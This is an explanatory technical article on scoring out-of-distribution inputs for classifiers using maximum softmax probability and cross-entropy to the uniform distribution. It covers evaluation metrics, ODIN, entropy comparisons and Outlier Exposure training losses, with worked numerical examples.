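# Maximum softmax probability and cross-entropy to the uniform distribution as scores for out-of-distribution detection

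## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it judged?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. A model that classifies photographs of skin lesions may receive a picture of a disease absent from its training set, or of no lesion at all, and it will still return a diagnosis. An OOD detector flags such inputs so that a person can review them or the system can switch to a safer fallback.

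Some detectors need only the class probabilities that the model already produces. An even spread of probability over the classes, rather than a sharp peak on one, suggests that the input is unfamiliar. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, H(U;p), both measure how far the probabilities are from even. MSP is the largest class probability, and H(U;p) is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability over all the classes.

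### Logits, softmax and the closed list of classes

A K-class classifier, nowadays usually a neural network, takes an input x and returns K real numbers z_1, …, z_K, one per class. These are the logits. They can be negative and they have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The probabilities p_k are all positive and sum to one. They depend only on the differences between logits, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and so do logits of 12, 11 and 10.

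The list of classes is closed, which causes a problem when an input belongs to none of them. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model for cats and dogs, which carries the implicit assumption that no other classes exist. The model has no output for "neither", so when it is given a fox, the two probabilities still sum to one and at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

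A classifier seldom gives an input like the fox 0.5 for each class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that the exponential in the softmax grows so fast that a small addition to one logit moves a lot of probability. When they fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted class received an average probability of 91%, which is useless as a measure of confidence. But they also found that OOD inputs tend to get lower maximum probabilities than familiar ones, and a detector only needs this difference.

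### Scores, thresholds and kinds of OOD input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector consists of a score S(x), which is one number per input, and a threshold λ. It accepts x as in-distribution (ID) if S(x) ≥ λ and flags it as OOD otherwise. The threshold sets the trade-off between false alarms and misses. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) choose λ using only ID data, so that a high fraction of ID inputs passes. The advantage is that this requires no OOD examples.

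What counts as OOD depends partly on the definition. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image classifiers, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) define it by labels. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, labels such as airplane, bird and truck are ID, while an apple or a mountain is OOD. They also give a general definition: a distribution is OOD if the regions that contain nearly all of its probability contain essentially none of the reference distribution's. Researchers still disagree about borderline cases. Valdenegro-Toro would count a cat as OOD if its breed is missing from the training set, whereas Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as ID because "dog" is still the right answer.

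OOD inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the training classes. CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but a hundred different classes, some of which are closely related to CIFAR-10 classes, as pickup trucks are to trucks. CIFAR-100 is therefore near-OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, while SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, is far-OOD. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, describes near-OOD data as differing from the ID data only in meaning, and far-OOD data as also differing obviously in style or domain. ImageNet's thousand classes make resemblance hard to define, so Zhang and colleagues instead sorted its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them.

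### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Three quantities from information theory measure how spread out a distribution is, or how far it is from another. Let p and q be probability distributions over the same K classes, and let log be the natural logarithm.

The Shannon entropy of p is

H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k

The entropy of p is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K for K classes, when p is uniform. For p = (0.9, 0.1), it is about 0.325, compared with a two-class maximum of log 2 ≈ 0.693.

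The cross-entropy from q to p takes the weights from q and the logarithms from p:

H(q;p) = −Σ q_k log p_k

With q = (0.7, 0.3) and p = (0.9, 0.1), the cross-entropy is 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 ≈ 0.765. Most of that comes from the second class, which has probability 0.3 under q but only 0.1 under p. Swapping q and p gives 0.441, so their order matters. Classifiers usually learn by minimising a cross-entropy in which q puts all its weight on the correct class y, so the sum reduces to −log p_y. For p = (0.9, 0.1), the loss is then 0.105 if the first class is correct and 2.303 if the second is.

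The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is what remains of the cross-entropy after subtracting the entropy of q:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q_k log(q_k / p_k) = H(q;p) − H(q)

In the example, H(q) ≈ 0.611, so KL(q‖p) ≈ 0.154. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on the order of the distributions, since KL(p‖q) ≈ 0.116. If q stays fixed while p varies from input to input, H(q) is constant, so ranking inputs by cross-entropy gives the same order as ranking them by KL(q‖p).

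### AUROC, AUPR and FPR95

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector because, if OOD inputs are rare, a detector that never flags anything is nearly always right, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out. They used two other measures that became standard, and a third became standard soon after.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate (the share of positives that the detector labels positive) against the false positive rate (the share of negatives that it labels positive) as the threshold varies across all its possible values. With ID as the positive class, AUROC is the probability that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random OOD input, with half credit for ties.

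Suppose three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three OOD inputs score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. There are nine ID–OOD pairs. The ID inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all three OOD inputs, and the one at 0.4 scores higher only than the OOD input at 0.3. The ID input therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 77.8%. If the OOD input at 0.5 had scored 0.4 instead, it would have tied with the ID input at 0.4. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC would have been 7.5/9, or 83.3%. A detector no better than chance gets 50%.

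AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is another name for the true positive rate, and precision is the share of inputs labelled positive that are positive. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR roughly equal to the proportion of positives in the test set, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without knowing that proportion. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tested with one OOD input for every five ID inputs, so a random detector would have an AUPR of about 17% with OOD inputs as the positives.

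FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, so lower is better.

Either class can be called "positive". The choice doesn't affect AUROC, because the same pairs are in the right order after we negate the scores and swap the labels, but it does affect the other two measures. With three inputs per class, a 95% true positive rate means catching all three positives, and AUPR is the average of the precision at each positive in the ranking. The results for the six scores above are as follows.

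| Measure | ID as positive | OOD as positive |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| AUPR | 86.7% | 80.6% |
| FPR95 | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Accepting all three ID inputs requires lowering the threshold to 0.4, which also accepts two of the three OOD inputs. Flagging all three OOD inputs requires raising it above 0.7, which also flags one of the three ID inputs. For the same scores, FPR95 is therefore twice as high when ID is the positive class (2/3) as when OOD is (1/3).

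Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced training detectors on an auxiliary set of outliers, count OOD as positive. Their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Liu and colleagues, like much later work, count ID as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. Both groups tested MSP on wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their average AUROCs are close, at 89.3% and 90.9% respectively, but their FPR95 figures are 34.9% and 51.0%. They used different OOD test sets, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the FPR95 gap comes from the convention.

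Papers still disagree on whether ID or OOD samples count as positive. The first version of OpenOOD counts ID as positive, while version 1.5 counts OOD. *AOE* (2026) reports the false positive rate of OOD samples, while *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports the rate of ID samples misclassified as OOD. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers do not state their choice. FPR95 values computed under different conventions should never appear in the same column of a results table.

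AUROC avoids this problem, but it summarises performance across all thresholds, while a deployed detector uses only one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a variant of MSP that rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input, on a CIFAR-10 network. Its AUROC against SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, was 89.9%. But with the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of ID images, it missed 50.9% of the SVHN images. At the same threshold, it missed only 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small object photographs.

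That result also suggests some caution about the words "near" and "far", because data that look plainly foreign to a person can be no easier for a given score to detect. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives further evidence. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, MSP has AUROCs of 78.5% and 82.1% on the two near-OOD datasets, and between 76.1% and 79.2% on the four far-OOD ones.

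### When two scores amount to the same detector

AUROC depends only on the order in which a score ranks the inputs. If one detector uses a probability as its score and another uses the logarithm of that probability, their scores differ but their rankings are the same, so their AUROC is too. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) calls two scores f and g equivalent if they have the same AUROC for every pair of ID and OOD distributions. It proves that f and g are equivalent exactly when f = φ(g) for some strictly increasing function φ.

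A strictly increasing φ preserves every "greater than" and every tie, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged. For the converse, suppose f and g have the same AUROC for all ID and OOD distributions. Take any two inputs x and x′, and let the ID distribution always produce x and the OOD distribution always produce x′. The AUROC of f is then 1, ½ or 0, according to whether f(x) is greater than, equal to or less than f(x′), and the same holds for g. Since the two AUROCs are equal, f and g order x and x′ the same way. This is true for every pair of inputs, so some strictly increasing φ turns g into f.

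A transformation of the scores that is increasing but not strictly increasing can change the AUROC. For example, replacing each of the six scores above by 1 if it is at least 0.6 and by 0 otherwise never reverses a pair, but it creates ties, which lower the AUROC from 77.8% to 66.7%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also prove that equivalent scores have the same false positive rate at any true positive rate, so FPR95 cannot separate them either. Two scores are not equivalent if they rank even one pair of inputs differently. Such a pair does not show which score is better, or whether the difference would affect results on a real benchmark. Two scores that are not equivalent can still have identical AUROCs on a particular dataset.

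The sign of a score is arbitrary, and papers differ on it. Hendrycks and colleagues use the negative of the largest class probability, so a higher score means more anomalous. Liu and colleagues flip the sign of their energy score so that in-distribution inputs score higher. From here on, a higher MSP or H(U;p) means more in-distribution, and a detector flags inputs that score below its threshold.

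## How does the maximum softmax probability score an input?

The MSP of an input x is the probability that the classifier gives to its own predicted class:

MSP(x) = max_k p_k

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranges from 1/K, when all K classes are equally probable, to 1. It needs no retraining or extra computation. *VOLTA* (2026), a study of calibration methods, describes MSP as the simplest and most widely used baseline for OOD detection.

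### From logits to score

Suppose a four-class classifier returns the logits 5, 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 159.5, so the MSP is 148.4/159.5 ≈ 0.930. If the top logit were 3 instead of 5, the sum would be 31.2 and the MSP would drop to 20.1/31.2 ≈ 0.644.

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula turns the fraction into a difference:

log MSP(x) = max_k z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j) = max z − LSE(z)

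LSE stands for log-sum-exp, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. In the example, LSE(z) = log 159.5 ≈ 5.072, so log MSP ≈ 5 − 5.072 = −0.072, and exp(−0.072) ≈ 0.930 again. LSE(z) exceeds the largest logit by at most log K, so log MSP lies between −log K and 0. Log MSP ranks inputs in the same order as MSP, so the two are equivalent as scores.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the exponential of the largest logit gives a third form, in which ŷ is the predicted class:

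MSP(x) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠ŷ} exp(−(z_ŷ − z_j)))

This expression depends only on the gaps between the top logit and the others. In the example, the gaps are 3, 4 and 5, and they contribute 0.050, 0.018 and 0.007 to the sum, so the runner-up class accounts for two thirds of it. Because only the gaps matter, two inputs with completely different logits can have the same confidence, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out.

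### Why unfamiliar inputs tend to score lower

Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct class on the training inputs. It doesn't constrain the network's output on inputs from other classes, so nothing guarantees that they will get a low MSP. They often do, and this seems to come from how networks compute their logits.

The last layer of a network receives a list of numbers h, the features, and computes each logit as a weighted sum of them, w_k·h, usually plus a small constant. Many features are active when the image contains a certain pattern and close to zero otherwise. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that an object of an unknown class contains fewer of these learned patterns, so fewer features add to any logit and the largest logit is lower. On this account, the detector responds mainly to the absence of familiar features rather than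 the presence of new ones.

They trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted the features with an activation above 1. Images of the six known classes had about ten such features on average, and images of the other four classes had about six. In a second experiment, they blurred the object in each photograph, but not the background, to find which features depended on the object. Features that responded to the object and counted in favour of the predicted class explained nearly all the variation in the largest logit among 857 images of unknown classes.

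This evidence concerns the largest logit, but MSP depends on the gaps between the largest logit and the others, so it would not change if all the logits fell by the same amount. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared average logits for in-distribution and OOD inputs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. It found that OOD inputs tend to have a lower top logit and higher remaining logits, so the gaps do narrow.

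*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) gives a geometric version of the argument. Without its constant, each logit equals ‖w_k‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_k, where θ_k is the angle between the features h and the weights w_k of class k. The length ‖h‖ reflects how strongly the features are present, and the angle reflects how closely their combination matches one typical of the class. Both ‖h‖ and the largest cosine tend to be smaller for OOD inputs. Halving ‖h‖ halves every logit, which lowers the MSP in the example above from 0.930 to 0.694.

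Suppose that the K weight vectors have length 1 and point in evenly spread directions, so that the cosine between any two of them is −1/(K − 1). If cos θ_k also has this value for every class except the predicted one, then

MSP(x) = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖h‖ (cos θ_ŷ + 1/(K − 1))))

so the score falls whenever either quantity falls. Real networks satisfy these assumptions only roughly, but the even spread does seem to matter. Pearce and colleagues fixed the last layer of a small network in several arrangements and trained the rest of it on three classes of handwritten digits. Accuracy was around 99.5% every time. Only the evenly spread arrangement and an ordinary trainable last layer gave high AUROCs against pictures of clothing, so a classifier can be very accurate and still have an uninformative MSP.

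They also fed about 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 × 9 pixels to a digit classifier. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy, but all had visible traces of digits. This suggests that the network does filter for the features of its own classes, at least when images are this small.

### The original experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP as a baseline for detecting OOD inputs and for detecting inputs that the classifier gets wrong. They also tested it on text and speech to see whether it worked outside image classification. For images, they used a three-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used linear classifiers and small neural networks for text, and a recurrent network for speech. The OOD inputs came from other datasets, artificial noise, or topics left out of training.

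| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC | Mean MSP of OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN (photographs of scenes) | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN | 91% | 56% |
| MNIST | notMNIST (typeface characters) | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
| Newswire | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newswire | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |
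| TIMIT (English speech) | Chinese speech | 85% | 64% |

The weakest result came from a part-of-speech tagger trained on newswire, where the detector scored each word separately. The AUROC was only 61% for weblogs, which are closer in style to newswire than tweets are, and 80% for tweets. The speech recogniser outputs a "blank" symbol with high confidence at most time steps, so Hendrycks and Gimpel left out the blank's logit when computing the softmax. MSP then separated clean recordings from ones with added background noise at AUROCs of 98% or more.

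For misclassification detection, the AUROC is the probability that a correctly classified test input has a higher MSP than a wrongly classified one. It was 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, falling as the classifiers' error rates rose. MSP can therefore help detect both misclassified and OOD inputs, which is convenient if the aim is to send every doubtful case to a person. But a difficult ID image can have as low an MSP as an OOD one. *VOLTA*, summarising earlier work, notes that many methods that improve on MSP for OOD detection are worse at separating correct predictions from errors.

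In the same experiments, the KL divergence between the softmax output and the uniform distribution performed much like MSP (reported in a footnote), but a more elaborate detector did better. To build it, Hendrycks and Gimpel added a decoder that reconstructs the input from the network's internal features, and trained a further module to tell clean inputs from distorted ones. On a second speech network, tested on noisy and Chinese recordings, the average AUROC rose from 80% with MSP to 97% with this detector. The distortions had hardly raised that network's error rate (30.4%, compared with 29.7% on the normal test set), so the softmax output gave little indication of them.

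### Poor confidence, useful ranking

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 90% of the inputs that it labels with a probability of about 0.9 should belong to the predicted class. An OOD input belongs to none of the classes, so any high probability on it is misleading. For example, the MNIST network's maximum softmax probability averaged 91% on Gaussian noise. It also averaged 86% on real digits that the network misclassified.

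Even so, MSP separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because most real digits scored higher still. The central distinction in Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper is between calibration, which depends on the values of the probabilities, and AUROC, which depends only on their order. If we replaced every MSP value m by 0.9 + 0.1m, the classifier's confidence would be at least 90% on every input, but the AUROC would stay the same. Conversely, a classifier that is right 70% of the time and assigns every input an MSP of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its MSP has an AUROC of 50%.

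This is another reason to set the threshold from the scores of ID data rather than from what a probability seems to mean. Flagging only inputs with an MSP below 0.5 would miss more than four fifths of the noise images, because their average MSP is 0.91.

### ODIN: temperature and input perturbation

If only the ranking of inputs matters, we can distort the probabilities in any way that improves it. ODIN, the first well-known refinement of MSP, does this in two ways. Liang, Li and Srikant designed it to work on an existing classifier without retraining (*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, 2017).

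ODIN first divides all the logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax:

p_k(x; T) = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

A temperature above 1 makes the output more even. It never changes which class comes first, but it can change the order in which MSP ranks two inputs. Liang and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a dog, whose logit for "dog" is close to the one for "cat" but far above those for vehicles. An OOD image may instead have one fairly large logit and several low ones that are close together. We can imitate this with invented logits for four classes:

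| Input | Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 10 | MSP at T = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (ID) | 9, 8, 0, 0 | 0.731 | 0.368 | 0.2512 |
| Unfamiliar image (OOD) | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.870 | 0.310 | 0.2506 |

At T = 1, the dog scores lower than the unfamiliar image because its two highest logits are close together. At T = 10 and T = 1000, the dog correctly scores higher, although at T = 1000 both scores are so close to 1/4 that they are meaningless as probabilities. At very high temperatures, the ranking depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others. Liang and colleagues found that raising T improved detection at first but made little further difference above about 100.

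The second step changes the input itself. ODIN computes the gradient of the log of the top probability with respect to every pixel, and then moves each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises that probability:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log max_k p_k(x; T))

The altered image x̃ then goes through the network, and its MSP at temperature T is the final score. Adversarial attacks use the same kind of step in the opposite direction, to lower the probability of the correct class. ODIN needs no label because it raises the probability of the class the network predicts. The method adds a backward pass and a second forward pass for each input.

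The step helps only if it raises the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. To first order, it adds ε‖∇_x log max_k p_k(x; T)‖₁ to the log of the score, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for ID images, even when an ID and an OOD image start with the same score, so the step moves the scores of the two groups apart.

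The first-order formula is only approximate at the step sizes that people use. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured ODIN's step on four ImageNet classifiers. The score changed in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but the median change was only 31% to 64% of the predicted size.

ODIN's reported gains over MSP were large. For a DenseNet (a convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced FPR95 on cropped Tiny ImageNet images from 34.7% to 4.3%, with ID as the positive class. The gains were much smaller on near-OOD data. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, AUROC rose only from 89.0% to 89.8%, and with the datasets swapped, it rose from 76.1% to 76.7%.

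### Why ODIN's tuning drew criticism

Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using OOD images. For each OOD dataset, they set aside 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε, and kept the combination with the lowest false positive rate on those images. They then tested on the rest of the same dataset. MSP did not have this advantage, and a deployed detector wouldn't either, since nobody can collect samples of every kind of unfamiliar input in advance. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) raised the problem for the field in general that the outliers available during development may differ from those encountered in use. They proposed an evaluation with three datasets to address it.

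Liang and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They tuned ODIN on one OOD dataset and tested it on others, again with CIFAR-10 as ID. For the DenseNet, the false positive rate on cropped Tiny ImageNet was 4.3% with six of the seven tuning sets and 6.6% with the other, compared with 34.7% for MSP. This is good evidence that the gains did not depend on an exact match between tuning and test data. But the seven sets were all scenes, objects or pure noise, so the check provides little evidence about near-OOD inputs, and tuning still required some OOD images.

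Later work found ε to be the harder of the two settings to choose. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) reports that there is no principled way to set it without OOD samples, and that small changes can harm performance. With CIFAR-100 as ID and SVHN as OOD, the best ε for a network trained on all the data did very badly for one trained on a tenth of it, and vice versa. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) criticizes the original procedure for producing a separate ε for every OOD dataset in the benchmark. It instead uses the single ε that gives the highest scores on held-out ID data, so tuning needs no OOD images.

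## How does cross-entropy to the uniform distribution score an input?

Unlike MSP, H(U;p) takes every class probability into account. The uniform distribution U gives each of the K classes a weight of 1/K, so its cross-entropy to the softmax output p is

H(U;p) = −(1/K) Σ log p_k

Suppose a three-class classifier returns p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The negative logarithms are 0.357, 1.609 and 2.303, and their average, 1.423, is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. A uniform output gives log 3 ≈ 1.099, and the more confident output (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) gives 3.077.

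Each term −log p_k is the classifier's loss if class k were the correct answer, so H(U;p) is the average loss over all classes. A confident classifier has a small loss for one class and large losses for all the others, which makes the average high.

The minimum of H(U;p) is log K, reached only when all K probabilities are equal. Because −log is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of −log p_k is at least −log of the average p_k. The average p_k is 1/K because the probabilities sum to one, so this lower bound is log K. H(U;p) has no maximum, since it grows without limit as any probability approaches zero.

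### Computing it from the logits

Since log p_k = z_k − LSE(z), averaging over the classes gives

H(U;p) = LSE(z) − mean(z)

For the logits 5, 2, 1 and 0 from the MSP example, LSE(z) ≈ 5.072 and the mean logit is 2, so H(U;p) ≈ 3.072. Lowering the top logit from 5 to 3 reduces H(U;p) to about 1.940.

The logit form is also the safe way to compute the score. With logits of 200, 0 and 0, the two smaller probabilities are about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so taking their logarithms gives an infinite score. In 16-bit arithmetic, this happens once a logit is about 17 below the top one. The logit form gives the correct answer, 200 − 66.7 = 133.3, if the program computes LSE(z) as max z + log Σ exp(z_k − max z) to prevent the exponentials from overflowing.

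The Python library pytorch-ood includes a version of the loss that Hendrycks and colleagues used for Outlier Exposure, their method of training on auxiliary outliers. In the library's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.oe*, the line for outliers computes the log-sum-exp of the logits minus their mean, which equals H(U;p). The formula in the accompanying documentation has the opposite sign and sums the logits instead of averaging them. That formula cannot be right, because adding a constant to every logit changes its value but not the softmax output.

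### A high value means in-distribution

H(U;p) is lowest when the output is uniform, so a high value indicates a familiar input. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore use −H(U;p) as their anomaly score. The sign is easy to get wrong because people usually take high entropy to mean uncertainty. Getting it wrong reverses the ranking, so a detector with an AUROC of 92% would appear to have one of 8%.

### Two KL divergences and two rankings

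The KL divergence between the output and the uniform distribution has two directions. *Deep Interpretable Classification and Weakly-Supervised Segmentation of Histology Images via Max-Min Uncertainty* (2020) writes out both as possible losses for making a classifier uncertain:

KL(U‖p) = H(U;p) − log K

KL(p‖U) = log K − H(p)

KL(U‖p) therefore ranks inputs exactly as H(U;p) does, while KL(p‖U) ranks them in the reverse order of the Shannon entropy H(p). Entropy is itself an OOD score, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists it separately from MSP as "predictive entropy".

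The two directions can rank inputs differently, as these outputs show:

| Output p | H(U;p) | KL(U‖p) | H(p) | KL(p‖U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 1.423 | 0.324 | 0.802 | 0.297 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.609 | 0.511 | 0.639 | 0.460 |
| (0.5, 0.499, 0.001) | 2.765 | 1.667 | 0.700 | 0.398 |
| (0.5, 0.499999, 0.000001) | 5.067 | 3.969 | 0.693 | 0.405 |

The output (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) is the most in-distribution of the four by entropy but only the third most by H(U;p), well behind two outputs that are split almost evenly between two classes.

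This is because H(U;p) weights the logarithm of every class's probability equally, whereas entropy multiplies each logarithm by the probability itself. In the third row, the class with probability 0.001 contributes 2.303 of the 2.765 in H(U;p), but only 0.007 of the 0.700 in the entropy. Reducing that probability by a further factor of a thousand nearly doubles H(U;p) and hardly changes the entropy. A high H(U;p) can therefore mean that the classifier gives some classes very low probabilities, even if it gives the rest similar ones.

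### The gradient

When H(U;p) serves as a training loss, its gradient determines how the logits change. The derivative of LSE(z) with respect to z_k is p_k, and the derivative of the mean is 1/K, so

∂H(U;p)/∂z_k = p_k − 1/K

Gradient descent on H(U;p) lowers the logit of every class with a probability above 1/K and raises the logit of every class below it. The K derivatives sum to zero, so a step doesn't change the mean logit. For p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the gradient with respect to the logits is (0.367, −0.133, −0.233). A step of size 1 changes the output to about (0.578, 0.272, 0.150) and reduces H(U;p) from 1.423 to 1.249.

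*AOE* uses this gradient to prove that a sufficiently small step never widens the gap between two logits. A step of size η shrinks the gap z_i − z_j by η(p_i − p_j), so the gaps between likely and unlikely classes shrink the most.

Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that a simpler loss that pushes down only the largest probability made a uniform output hard to reach. Lowering the probability of one class can raise another until it becomes the new maximum, which the next round of training then has to lower. A loss that acts on all the classes at once avoids this problem. They chose the sum of |1/K − p_k| over the K classes, which they preferred to KL because it is a symmetric distance. A near-zero probability adds at most 1/K to this loss.

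### Is minimising H(U;p) the same as maximising entropy?

Papers often describe cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, H(U;p), and softmax entropy as the same thing. In *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020) retrained a network that labels every pixel of a street scene so that it would also recognise unknown objects on the road. They used everyday photographs as outliers and minimised H(U;p) on them, which they called "equivalent to maximizing the softmax entropy". At test time, however, they scored pixels by softmax entropy instead of H(U;p).

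Their argument for the equivalence is that H(U;p) is never below log K, entropy is never above log K, and both equal log K only when the output is uniform. This proves that the two objectives have the same optimum, but they can rank other outputs differently. In the table, moving from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.499, 0.001) raises both the entropy, which should be maximized, and the loss, which should be minimized. This disagreement matters because a network that must still classify familiar pixels will seldom produce exactly uniform outputs on every unfamiliar one.

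There is a good reason why their procedure can work anyway. If we take a small gradient step of size η on the logits to reduce H(U;p), the entropy changes, to first order, by

η Σ p_k² (log p_k + H(p))

This sum is the covariance between p_k and log p_k when we draw the class k from p. Because log p_k increases with p_k, the covariance is positive unless the output is already uniform. In the one-step example above, the entropy rises from 0.802 to 0.956. The result applies to steps on the logits, and only approximately to real training, which changes weights that all inputs share. Chan and colleagues found that entropy separated unknown objects from familiar pixels more clearly after retraining.

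Maximising entropy directly would be slow to correct the outliers that most need it, those with confident wrong predictions, because the entropy gradient nearly vanishes when the classifier is very confident. For an output of (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), the derivative of the entropy with respect to the top logit has a size of only 0.014, while that of H(U;p) is 0.665.

### When a uniform target is the wrong one

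If an input contains no information about its class, the best prediction is the class prior, or the frequency of each class. This prior is uniform only when the classes are balanced. If 90% of the lesions in a two-class training set are benign, a classifier that finds no class information in an image should output (0.9, 0.1), which has an H(U;p) of 1.204. A real lesion that looks equally likely to be benign or malignant gets the minimum score, 0.693, so the detector would flag the lesion before the uninformative image.

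Replacing U with the prior π gives the score H(π;p) = −Σ π_k log p_k, which is lowest when p = π. The uninformative image now scores 0.325 and the ambiguous lesion 0.693. In logits, the score is LSE(z) − Σ π_k z_k, and its derivative with respect to z_k is p_k − π_k. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest the prior as a training target for imbalanced data, but found that the uniform distribution worked well enough on their datasets.

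The prior is the better target when the imbalance is large and unfamiliar inputs produce outputs close to it. However, scoring against the prior makes familiar images from the common class harder to distinguish from unfamiliar ones. A confident benign prediction of (0.99, 0.01) gets only 0.470, not far above the minimum, while an equally confident malignant prediction gets 4.146.

*AOE* also objects to the uniform target, even when the classes are balanced, because it ignores an outlier's resemblance to particular classes. If the classes are cat, dog and truck, a school bus used as an outlier resembles a truck more than a cat, but a uniform target trains the network to give all three classes the same probability. The paper instead proposes using the network's own output as the target, softened by a temperature learned during training. This keeps some of the preference for "truck" while still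 reducing confidence. When the outliers resemble none of the classes, the softened target is close to uniform.

### From training loss to detection score

Hendrycks and Gimpel had already tried a KL divergence between the output and the uniform distribution as a score in 2016, but it became prominent as a training loss. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, added a term to the usual classification loss:

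E_in[−log p_y] + β E_out[KL(U‖p)]

The first term is the average loss on labelled ID inputs. The second pushes the outputs on OOD inputs towards uniform, and β sets its weight. The paper's text describes the divergence as "from the predictive distribution" to the uniform one, but the formula puts U first. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes the method as maximising entropy, so the formula is a more reliable source for the direction than the text.

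The method needs OOD inputs to train on, and its performance depends heavily on which ones are used. When Lee and colleagues used house numbers from SVHN as the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC of MSP against other SVHN images rose from 46.6% to 99.9%, but the AUROC against Tiny ImageNet, which the classifier had not seen, fell from 39.6% to 31.8%. In a two-dimensional toy problem, training with 100 outliers scattered over a large area left the classifier overconfident near the training data, while training with 100 from a smaller area around the data made it confident only on the data.

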